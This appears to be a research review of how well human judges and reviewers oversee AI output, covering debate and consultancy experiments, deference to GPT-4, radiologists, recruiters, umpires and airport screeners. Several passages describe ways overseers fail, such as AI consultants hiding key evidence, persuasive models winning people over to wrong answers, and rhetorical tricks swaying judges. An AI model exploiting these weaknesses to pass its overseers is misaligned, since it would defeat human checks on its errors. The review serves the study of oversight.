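Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took questions from the same collection, but their judges never saw the stories. They had to rely on human experts who could quote short passages, in either a debate or an ordinary consultancy. The judge could ask for more rounds before stating a final probability, and her score was

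log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability she gave to the right answer and t is the number of times she continued. The logarithmic part is a proper scoring rule, and the second part charges her for each extra round. If she continues twice and then says 80%, she scores −0.42 if she is right and −2.42 if she is wrong.

Judges earned an hourly wage, and their scores determined their place on a leaderboard but not their pay. The screen showed what they would score for each possible right answer, and they learned the right answer after each session. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, debate did no better than consultancy.

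Michael and colleagues didn't compare this arrangement with any other. Their 19 participants included 12 students from a university debating team and six members of the research team, who probably already cared about doing well. Even so, in a third of the mistakes in human debates, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing her mind. The penalty for continuing was small. A judge who is 90% sure expects to lose 0.47 points from her remaining doubt, so another round is worthwhile if it is likely to remove about a tenth of that loss. But the judges tended to be overconfident when they were nearly certain, and an overconfident judge will stop too soon under any proper scoring rule.

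Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as the experts and paid the judges $35 an hour. During training, judges saw the right answers and a quadratic score meant to encourage honest probabilities. Many concluded that they should always claim as much confidence as possible. That would be correct under the linear rule described earlier, but it lowers the expected score under a quadratic one.

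Khan and colleagues removed the score and instead asked judges to aim for well-calibrated probabilities. They also paid judges to spend an hour or two on a calibration game. In the main experiment, judges of debates were somewhat underconfident, and their doubts were informative. For non-interactive debates, Khan and colleagues set aside verdicts given with less than 75% confidence. That left 65% of the verdicts, of which 94% were right. This fits the evidence that people often report their beliefs honestly when asked, although no group kept the score for comparison.

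Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. They were right 60% of the time on a separate set of questions, which they answered without expert help. Khan and colleagues read the records of all 161 wrong verdicts and listed what had contributed to each.

| Contributing cause | Wrong verdicts in consultancy | Wrong verdicts in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of the consultant | 74% | n/a |
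| Judge trusted the consultant without plausible evidence | 14% | n/a |
| Judge misread something or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| Expert on the right side chose poor quotes | 13% | 67% |

These figures suggest a limit to how much higher pay could have helped. Judges were wrong in 12% of debates, and inattention contributed to a quarter of those errors, so perfect attention would have raised accuracy by about three percentage points at most. In consultancy, eliminating both inattention and unfounded trust would have raised it by at most five or six points. The most common problem there was that the consultant hid the evidence, which judges couldn't find themselves because they weren't allowed to read the story.

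More persuasive consultants made this worse, at least when the judge was an AI model. As Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, consultants' success at persuading the judge rose more for wrong answers than for right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. There is less evidence about people, but in a separate experiment with 519 human judgments, the strongest model persuaded people more often than two weaker models did. Every consultant was right half the time, so people had no good reason to agree with the strongest model more often.

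### An adviser who is usually right

A judge who hears from an ordinary consultant has no reason to prefer the consultant's answer before examining the evidence. Michael and colleagues' judges began 91% of their debates by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. An overseer of a usually reliable AI does have a reason to prefer its answer from the start, because that answer is likely to be correct.

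The next table, calculated for this report, applies Michael and colleagues' score to a judge who knows her adviser's answer and how often the adviser is right. She can ask for another round, which lowers her score by 0.05 and gives her evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, with errors unrelated to the adviser's.

| Adviser's accuracy | Expected score without another round | Gain from the evidence | Gain after paying for the round |
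|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | 0.119 | +0.069 |
| 75% | −0.81 | 0.090 | +0.040 |
| 95% | −0.29 | 0.023 | −0.027 |
| 99% | −0.08 | 0.005 | −0.045 |

The same scoring rule gives a judge an incentive to keep questioning an ordinary consultant, but to stop at once if the adviser is right more than about 88% of the time. Good results in ordinary consultancy are therefore little evidence that a score or a bonus would keep overseers making an effort when they work with a capable AI.

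Debate can keep the judge in the first row even when the AI is very accurate, but only if she doesn't know which answer the AI favours. Recchia and colleagues doubt that this will always be possible. A developer might ask people to evaluate a claim that its model has already made, or one they can easily guess it would make, such as that it is trustworthy. The evaluators would then start with an opinion about the answer, whatever method they used afterwards.

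### A bonus for good questioning

Recchia and colleagues studied judges who knew the AI's answer and knew it was usually right. In the first of two experiments, 192 online participants talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. Each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The chatbot had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

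The judges were right 55% of the time on their own. After talking to the chatbot for about seven minutes per question, they were right 71% of the time, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by copying its direct answers.

Everyone received about £18 and could earn a £6 bonus, but the researchers told only a randomly chosen half of the participants about the bonus. Over the following month or two, the researchers would show another AI each participant's conversations and ask it to imitate their questioning. Participants would earn the bonus if this raised the AI's accuracy on 72 similar questions by at least ten percentage points, whether or not their own answers were correct.

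Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on participants' accuracy or on the probabilities they gave to the right answer and to the chatbot's answer. Nobody earned the bonus, which required 85%. The best imitation reached 84.9%.

The experiment could easily have missed a useful effect of the bonus. Recchia and colleagues chose the sample size to give an 85% chance of detecting a small difference between the participants' final accuracy and the chatbot's, not an effect of the bonus. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the test of the bonus had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of eight or nine percentage points in accuracy. Each participant had only one question that the chatbot got wrong, and on those questions the difference would have had to be about 20 points for the same chance of detection. The bonus was also only a remote chance of £6 for teaching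 an AI to ask good questions, which gave participants only an indirect reason to find the right answers themselves.

Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the chatbot's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the chatbot had supported the right answer during the conversation, so participants could succeed by believing it. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. Questioning therefore exposed or corrected the error in about one in five of the 192 cases. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would work less well against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception, and today's models are far more capable than GPT-3.5.

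The experiment's other intervention worked a little better. Before the conversation, a random half of the participants read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. These participants moved less towards the chatbot's own answer and, in an exploratory analysis, were more accurate when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the planned test found no significant benefit. The probabilities they gave were also less accurate, perhaps because people who simply trust an AI that is right 75% of the time end up fairly well calibrated.

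### Fifteen dollars for each right answer

In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues did pay for correct answers, but didn't assign the payment at random. They hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers stated a probability, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, stated a new probability, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI. Half the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. GPT-4's answers were right on 75% of the questions.

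The first 67 freelancers earned $17.50 per question whether or not they were right. The remaining 39 earned the same, plus a bonus of $15 for each right answer on 45 of the questions, up to $675.

| What freelancers saw | Accuracy without the bonus | Accuracy with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | 74% | 74% |
| AI's answer and research questions | 72% | 75% |

Among people who saw only the AI's answer, the bonus made no visible difference. The published averages and spreads suggest a margin of error of about three points. People with the research questions did slightly better when there was a bonus, but Recchia and colleagues changed several other things at the same time. They let freelancers stop early if more research seemed pointless, and they required written reasoning, which had previously earned an extra $100. Without the bonus, people with the research questions did worse than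 those without them. Experts judged that only about 40% of these questions were likely to help.

The freelancers' confidence is more worrying than their accuracy. After doing their research, they believed the AI's answers more strongly than before, even when the answers were wrong. This was also true of those who could earn $15 for being right. Sensible deference can explain why people initially believe a usually reliable AI, but not why further research makes them more confident in its mistakes. If they weigh evidence correctly, their confidence in a wrong answer should fall on average as they learn more.

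Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. Someone who confirmed one true statement in the AI's explanation may have become more confident in its conclusion. It is also possible that GPT-4 had learned its mistakes from the kind of web pages the freelancers found, in which case an unbiased search would have turned up the same errors. A larger bonus would help little in either case, because people who think their research has confirmed an answer have no reason to keep checking.

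Ten other freelancers researched the questions without seeing any AI answers and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was very small, and Recchia and colleagues didn't assign people to it at random. But if the true figure is near 73%, the AI's answers added almost nothing to the freelancers' accuracy.

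However, judgments made without the AI could be much more useful to a company. If the unaided judges made errors unrelated to GPT-4's, they would disagree with it on about 38% of questions, and a specialist who settled those disagreements correctly would raise final accuracy to about 93%. (This is an original calculation, and shared errors would lower the figure.) The freelancers who saw GPT-4's answers first were just as accurate, but they probably agreed with it much more often, so fewer of its mistakes would reach the specialist.

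### Answering what one knows

An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging. People who talked to a language model answered questions more accurately than people alone or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations to find out why.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If careful questioning had exposed the model's mistakes, longer conversations might have ended in right answers more often. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest. On reading comprehension questions, where people might have contributed skills the model lacked, conversation length made no difference.

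The reanalysis is inconclusive because difficult questions might lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, whatever strategy people use. But the explanation is plausible, because the strategy it describes is also the best one for the reviewer with expertise in a narrow area.

If it is right, the benefit will shrink as models improve. The reviewer's knowledge of the familiar fifth of the questions would add 46 right answers per thousand when the AI is 75% accurate, but only six when it is 95% accurate. A company that measured the benefit with an old model and then installed a better one would expect too much from its reviewers, even if they worked just as hard and used the same sensible policy.

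### Debate in 2026

In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model. Carro and colleagues later found that reading debates improved people's judgments on technical topics, but they compared debate with ordinary rather than open consultancy.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical tricks can mislead judges who have a financial reason to be right. Each of their 369 participants judged one debate between AI models about who had committed the crime in a detective story. Participants earned $4.50, plus 50 cents for identifying the culprit. If rereading the debate raised a participant's chance of being right by ten percentage points, it would raise her expected pay by five cents, the equivalent of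 ten seconds' pay at the study's rate of $18 an hour.

The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to include jargon, fallacies, extra length, or an early claim meant to influence how judges interpreted what followed. These changes moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), partly because the researchers kept only debates in which the changes swayed at least one AI judge. The study therefore shows that such tricks can work on paid judges, but not how often an AI would use them or whether a larger bonus would protect people.

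Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues describe this as an effect of speaking order. But the experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the difference could also arise because two stories were easier than the others.

Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other factors such as motive or opportunity. Telling judges what kind of evidence to look for might therefore help more than paying them a little extra, although people who noticed the physical evidence may have understood the story better.

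*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared debate with open consultancy, but its judges were AI models, so it has no bearing on pay. In open consultancy, one model answered a programming or logic problem and argued for its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The first model's argument made the judge more likely to approve the answer, whether or not it was right. Debate added a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer. In three of five pairings of models, the share of wrong answers that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points when the critic was added, and the judge did not reject many more right ones.

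The critic didn't help in the other two pairings. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the answer much less often after the critic gave its opinion. The judge treated that opinion as testimony to summarise, when it should have tested the claims. Human judges might also defer to a critic instead of the original AI. If so, a bonus would need to make them check the critic's claims, because they could reject more of the original AI's answers simply by trusting the critic instead.

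Results from weak AI judges also suggest that debate may involve a trade-off when the AI is usually right. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which one AI chose the answer it preferred and another argued against it. The judges were more accurate than under open consultancy when the first AI was wrong, but less accurate when it was right, and debate had no consistent advantage overall. If an AI is 95% accurate, a method that prevents ten mistaken approvals for every hundred wrong answers prevents five errors per thousand answers. Wrongly rejecting just over half a percent of the right answers would cancel that benefit.

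### Choosing careful judges

Most of these researchers relied more on selecting good judges than on paying for good verdicts. Parrish and colleagues kept the more accurate half of a pool of 32. For their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired only freelancers who had completed a short trial carefully. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a study of claims about COVID-19, used 68 judges for consultancy and then chose 51 of them for debate because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Any difference between debate and consultancy in that study could partly reflect this selection.

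Selection can also act as an incentive. A judge paid $35 an hour has a reason to work carefully if she could lose her job for careless work, even when no single verdict affects her pay. Khan and colleagues required judges to explain every verdict in writing. After a trial week, they removed nine of the first 30 because their explanations were poor or they agreed too little with the other judges. The researchers ignored accuracy because in real oversight nobody may know the right answers. When they checked afterwards, ranking judges by agreement gave much the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

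This is a simple form of the peer comparison discussed earlier, and it worked partly because copying a consultant was not a reliable way to agree with other judges. Each judge's consultant argued for a randomly chosen answer, so two judges who always believed their consultants would often have disagreed. In open consultancy, every judge would hear the AI argue for the answer it preferred. Judges who copied it would then agree on every question, and the same test would select them as the best.

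## Evidence from professionals with real consequences

Participants in online experiments usually lose a few cents when they accept a wrong answer. A radiologist who accepts one may harm a patient and face a lawsuit, and a tennis umpire who makes a bad call may see it replayed to the stadium. If small bonuses fail only because they are small, these professionals should judge more carefully than the participants do. The evidence about professionals is harder to interpret than the experiments, because researchers can't assign lawsuits or careers at random and often don't know the right answers.

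| Setting | What was at stake | What researchers assigned at random | Source of the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters using AI | Up to $20 and possible future work | Quality of the AI | Applicants' test scores |
| Radiologists using AI | For some, a chance of $120 | Access to the AI, and the bonus | Opinions of five experts |
| Mock jurors judging radiologists | Nothing, since the lawsuits were imaginary | Details of the case | The story itself |
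| Tennis umpires | Public correction | Nothing | Cameras tracking the ball |
| Trainee airport screeners | Their final evaluation | Nothing | Simulated bags |
| Radiologists screening for breast cancer | Patients' lives and possible lawsuits | Nothing | Cases with known diagnoses |

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes an experiment in which Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to screen 44 job applications each for a client that wanted people good at mathematics. The advertisement for recruiters presented the screening as ordinary work and mentioned possible future contracts. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that tested mathematical ability, so every decision had a right answer.

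Recruiters received their usual hourly rate, averaging about $40, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Some worked without AI. Each of the others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and knew how accurate it was. After 12 practice applications with feedback, the recruiters judged 32 more without feedback.

| Estimated average, last 32 applications | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Almost perfect AI |
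|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's recommendation | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters spent much less time on each application with the 85% accurate AI than with the 75% accurate one. Dell'Acqua attributes this to a better AI giving people less reason to make an effort. If so, people should work hardest without AI, but recruiters with the weaker AI took ten seconds longer than those without AI. Perhaps its questionable recommendations made them recheck the applications.

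The extra time barely improved accuracy. The one-point difference in correct decisions between recruiters using the two imperfect AIs could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point measure that also counted recruiters' confidence, those with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference on the border of statistical significance.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85% accurate AI would have gained about ten percentage points in accuracy by following it every time. Although they had relaxed, they still overruled it too often. Even recruiters who had read that their AI was right in more than 99% of cases rejected 15% of its recommendations. Collins also notes that the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" rather than "well", which could have caused some of the differences.

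By this report's own rough estimate from the published averages, recruiters with the 85% accurate AI rejected about half of its wrong recommendations and 22% of its right ones. For the 75% accurate AI, the estimates are 95% and 31%. People who are right 72% of the time on their own are very unlikely to catch 95% of the AI's errors, so the 53% in the table may not measure simple agreement with the AI. The comparison of how often recruiters followed each AI therefore needs caution.

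All the recruiters could earn the same bonus, so the experiment can't show what effect the bonus had. It evidently didn't make them use the full hour Dell'Acqua paid them for, since 44 applications at 20 to 30 seconds each take only 15 to 22 minutes. If the bonus rose linearly with accuracy, each additional correct decision earned about 63 cents.

Experienced recruiters gained more than others from the weaker AI but less from the almost perfect one. Compared with having no AI, the weaker AI raised experienced recruiters' accuracy by 3.1 points and other recruiters' by 0.4. The almost perfect AI raised experienced recruiters' accuracy by 10.9 points and other recruiters' by 16.8. Dell'Acqua suggests that experienced recruiters were more inclined to think for themselves, which lowers accuracy when the AI is nearly always right.

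### A bonus for radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, assigned a bonus at random. They asked 227 radiologists to read past patients' chest X-rays and estimate how likely various conditions were. They also varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who may have been wrong.

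The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its probabilities, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but they became no more accurate overall. They improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and got worse when it gave an intermediate one. Access to clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced their average error by 4%.

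To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave each source of evidence. An ideal reasoner would give full weight (1) to both her own reading and whatever the AI adds to it. The radiologists gave 0.88 to their own reading and 0.26 to the AI. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 20% likely, and the AI reports a finding that is nine times as likely when the condition is present as when it is absent. (This is an original example based on the estimated weights.) If the report is entirely new information, her estimate should rise to 69%, but she would raise it only to about 34%. If the report reflects only a shadow she has already taken into account, her estimate should stay at 20%, but she would still raise it to about 34%. She would therefore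 rely on the AI too little in the first case and too much in the second, and a larger reward for accuracy wouldn't give her the information she needs to distinguish them.

The bonus, a chance to win $120 under the binarized scoring rule described earlier, had no measurable effect on accuracy. Without the bonus, radiologists who saw only the X-ray were off by an average of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimated effect of the bonus on this figure was zero, with a margin of error of about 0.02. Radiologists with the bonus spent about four seconds less on each patient, out of more than two and a half minutes, but this difference could be due to chance.

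Radiologists with the bonus may have relied on the AI more. Seeing the AI's assessment of an X-ray moved their probabilities closer to it by 0.054, compared with 0.033 for radiologists without the bonus. That difference would be significant by itself, but a joint test of all the ways the bonus might have affected reliance was not significant (p = 0.17). If the effect is real, it matches the experiment on the prices of flats in Vienna, where pay for accuracy increased reliance on an algorithm.

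The chance to win $120 was also a weaker incentive than it seems. If the experimenters drew the random number uniformly between 0 and 1, a typical radiologist already had about an 87% chance of winning, judging by the errors on the two main conditions. Eliminating every error would have added about $16 to her expected pay, or 26 cents for each of 60 patients. The researchers paid the radiologists' companies between $7.50 and $13 per patient, regardless of accuracy.

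The radiologists knew that none of these readings would affect a patient's care. But other radiologists had read the same X-rays when the patients were in hospital, and Agarwal and colleagues found no discernible difference in accuracy between the two groups. The prospect of harming a real patient apparently had little effect on accuracy. The comparison wasn't randomised, though, so greater skill among the study's participants could have made up for less effort.

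### How jurors treat doctors who disagree with an AI

A lawsuit could cost a radiologist far more than any of these bonuses is worth. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in imaginary malpractice cases, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers varied whether an AI had read the scan, what it had found and whether jurors learned how often it made mistakes.

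| What jurors learned about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI had also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI had also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI had found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Jurors were much harsher on a radiologist who overruled a correct AI than on one who made the same mistake without AI. Agreeing with an AI that was wrong gave the radiologist some protection, especially if jurors knew the AI was fallible. Bernstein thinks people often assume AI "gets everything perfect".

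These figures allow a rough estimate of how the law would influence a cautious radiologist. This is an original calculation, and it assumes that the chance of a lawsuit and the damages don't depend on what the AI found. Suppose a false alarm brings her a tenth of the legal risk of a bleed missed without AI. If she only wants to minimise that risk, she should report a bleed whenever she thinks it is more than 9% likely. Her threshold falls to 7% if the AI has flagged a bleed and rises to 10% if it has given the all-clear.

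The AI therefore changes her decision only within a narrow range. Most of the pressure to accept its flags comes from how little she risks by raising a false alarm, which would lead her to accept nearly every flag even if jurors never heard about the AI. But nobody asked these jurors about a radiologist who followed a false flag. In a stroke patient, a false report of bleeding could lead doctors to withhold a clot-dissolving drug, so the real risk may be more than a tenth.

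Legal scholars had expected liability to discourage the use of AI. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes an argument that doctors are safest if they follow standard care and use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2020) tested this argument with 2,000 American adults. Each read about a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice.

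Participants held the doctor less liable for accepting the AI's advice than for rejecting it when the AI had recommended standard treatment. Rejecting a recommendation of unusual treatment gave the doctor no similar protection. Tobia and colleagues conclude that the law may encourage doctors to use such tools. Both studies suggest that an overseer who fears lawsuits has a reason to agree with the AI, at least when it recommends standard treatment or raises an alarm.

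Hospitals can weaken this pressure by having radiologists read scans without the AI first. In a later experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. 74.7% sided with the patient when she had read the scan only once, with the AI's finding in view, compared with 52.9% when she had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

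Reading the scan first without AI protects the radiologist in court and also gives the hospital a judgment that the AI hasn't influenced, which independent oversight requires. The experiment can't separate the benefit of reading the scan without AI from the benefit of reading it twice. It is also unclear whether a double reading would protect a radiologist when the AI had missed the problem too (AJMC, 2026).

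The percentages may not carry over to court, because mock jurors read a short description and answer alone, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other. These studies also measure how the public assigns blame, not what doctors do in response.

### Umpires whom a machine can overrule

Tennis provides evidence of how professionals respond when some mistakes become more awkward than others. In 2006, tournaments began to let players challenge line calls. When a player does, a camera system called Hawk-Eye shows on a large screen where the ball landed, and officials have to reverse a wrong call in front of the crowd. Umpires make their calls before they see Hawk-Eye's result, so they can't copy it.

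Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 109 men's tennis matches played before players could challenge calls with 589 played afterwards. Hawk-Eye, which has an average error of 3.6 millimetres, was already recording where balls landed at some of the earlier tournaments, so the researchers could also check calls that nobody had challenged.

After challenges began, umpires called more close balls "in". Within 20 millimetres of the line, the share of balls landing out that they wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, while the share of balls landing in that they wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points.

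Umpires may have moved towards wrongly calling balls "in" because the rules make that mistake easier to correct. Reversing such a call during a rally normally gives the point to the other player. A wrong "out" call stops play, and the chair umpire must then decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start a second argument. However, players' challenges corrected a larger share of wrong "in" calls (34%) than of wrong "out" calls (22%).

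After Hawk-Eye overturned a call, umpires were also more likely to make the opposite call on close balls later in the match. This shift was stronger when the overturned call was "out".

Almog and colleagues found no sign that umpires became careless because the machine would catch their mistakes, which is one worry about automatic correction. Among all balls within 100 millimetres of the line, the error rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, which could be chance. On slower shots, which give umpires more time to look, it fell by 2.3 points, though the evidence for that is also weak. The prospect of public correction had a clearer effect on which mistakes umpires made than on how many they made.

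Nearly all the matches without challenges were played before those with them, so something else could have changed in the meantime. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments observed both with and without challenges, the shift in errors was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant. But the changes within matches, which don't depend on comparing different years, were in the same direction.

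Like the radiologist facing a lawsuit, an umpire on a close call has to decide under uncertainty and would find one mistake more troublesome than the other. The umpires' behaviour makes it more plausible that liability would change doctors' decisions. The umpires' total error rate barely changed, which is another reason to measure missed errors and false alarms separately.

### Planted weapons and rare threats

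Airport security has used planted errors with feedback longer than any other kind of oversight, through a system called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message explaining that the threat was a test if she reported it, or showing what she missed if she let the bag through. She gets practice during normal work, and her employer can measure how many of the planted threats she finds.

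Airports introduced the system because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as the laboratory search experiments described earlier found. Higher stakes don't remove this problem. A screener may work for years without seeing a bomb, and that experience teaches her to expect every bag to be safe.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners*, had 125 new American screeners search simulated bags for threats as part of the final evaluation of their training. In the first three rounds, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat, and the screeners received no feedback. In the fourth round, half of the bags contained a threat, and the screeners received feedback after each bag. In the fifth, threats were rare again.

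The screeners found a larger share of the threats when threats were common. They also did better in the last round than in the first three, and were more willing to report a threat. A short burst of frequent threats with feedback may therefore keep people alert for a while afterwards. But all the screeners did the rounds in the same order, so practice could explain some of the improvement. People who are more willing to report threats also usually raise more false alarms.

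Doctors responsible for patients' lives show the same weakness. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer did not become noticeably more common in the radiologists' daily work. Later, six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a session where half of the patients had cancer.

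Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work, where as far as they knew a mistake could have killed someone, and 12% in the special session, a test with no patients waiting. This is strong evidence that high stakes don't cancel the effect of rarity, although the comparison covers only 50 cancers, and radiologists may concentrate harder in a special session for reasons unrelated to rarity.

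Some of this effect may be sensible, because when a problem is rare, most faint signs of it are false alarms. The same is true for someone reviewing a 99% accurate AI. But a radiologist also has to consider that missing a cancer is far worse than ordering an unnecessary second test.

Airports can't easily show how much their planted images help. They use the system on all their screeners at once, so there is no comparison group, and a score on planted weapons doesn't measure how many real ones get through. The method also depends on planting the right kind of target, as Becker and colleagues' experiment showed. Airports know roughly what guns, knives and bombs look like on an X-ray, but an AI developer can't list in advance all the mistakes its next model will make.

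## What the evidence implies for oversight that relies on human judgment

AI developers use people's judgments to train models, decide debates and check facts. Companies that run AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, also have people approve risky actions. In each case, the person has to contribute something the AI hasn't already supplied.

The usefulness of reviewers' approvals for training depends on the gap between how often they approve right answers and how often they approve wrong ones. If a reviewer approves 98% of both, training rewards right and wrong answers equally. In the invented bonus example from the first section, becoming somewhat better at spotting errors made the reviewer's final answers less accurate, but it also widened this gap from zero to 15 percentage points, which made her approvals more useful as training labels.

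Debate requires a judge whom either side can persuade. If she knows which answer the AI favours and believes the AI is right 95% of the time, she starts at odds of 19 to 1 in favour of that answer. The opponent then needs evidence that is 19 times as likely if the AI is wrong as if it is right, just to make her undecided. If she had started with no preference, evidence twice as likely would have persuaded her that the AI was probably wrong. And if the opponent can't win by exposing a mistake, training it on her verdicts won't teach it to look for mistakes.

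A fact-checker needs evidence that doesn't come from the AI, and the AI's answer must not determine how she interprets that evidence. In Recchia and colleagues' study, freelancers did their own research online but still became more confident in GPT-4's mistakes after reading its answers.

Someone who approves an agent's actions often sees only the agent's description of what it is about to do. To judge independently, she needs to see the command or the files it would change. She also has to stay alert through long runs of harmless requests. If she handles 200 requests a day and one in a thousand is harmful, she will see about one harmful request a week. The evidence about agents is mostly indirect, but in Skitka's flight simulation, students followed about four of six wrong instructions even though reliable gauges were in view.

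### When reviewers share their mistakes

Developers often collect several judgments on each case and average them, in the hope that individual errors will cancel out. If the errors of n reviewers are equally variable and every pair has correlation ρ, the average is only as precise as the average of this many independent reviewers:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Five reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent reviewers (5/4.2). Hiring more barely helps, because even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.25 independent reviewers.

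Deference can easily produce a correlation this high. As an example calculated for this report, suppose five reviewers are each right on 70% of yes/no questions when they work alone. They are then shown the answers of an AI that is 95% accurate, and each reviewer copies the AI on a random 96.5% of questions and answers the rest alone. The reviewers' errors then correlate at 0.8. When the AI is wrong, a majority rejects its answer about once in 7,000 cases. If the reviewers had all worked alone, a majority would have rejected it 84% of the time.

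The independent majority would also reject 16% of the AI's right answers, so the company should treat a rejection as a reason to recheck the answer. But the reviewers who copy the AI are worth even less than the figure of 1.2 suggests, because the answer they share is the AI's, which the company already has.

### Giving people the cases where they can help

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) explores ways to combine people with a more accurate AI. In this Google DeepMind study, online workers and an AI fact-checker judged 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users. Trained specialists supplied the correct answers.

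The AI split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It made 50 attempts at each sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave that verdict.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, individual workers on 75.1%, and a majority vote of the workers on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the workers' majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the workers' verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

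Sending people only the cases the AI is unsure about leaves many errors unchecked. The published figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, and that about 125 of them were on sentences it was confident about, which people would not review. A company that routes cases by confidence should therefore also have people check a random sample of the confident answers.

Jain and colleagues then gave groups of workers different amounts of help from the AI. The table shows individual workers' accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences. The last figure is an estimate from the published averages.

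| What workers saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |

Only the quotations significantly improved overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. The reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right but misled people when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused overreliance. Arguments for both verdicts, as in a debate, neither helped nor misled people, perhaps because the workers ignored the long texts.

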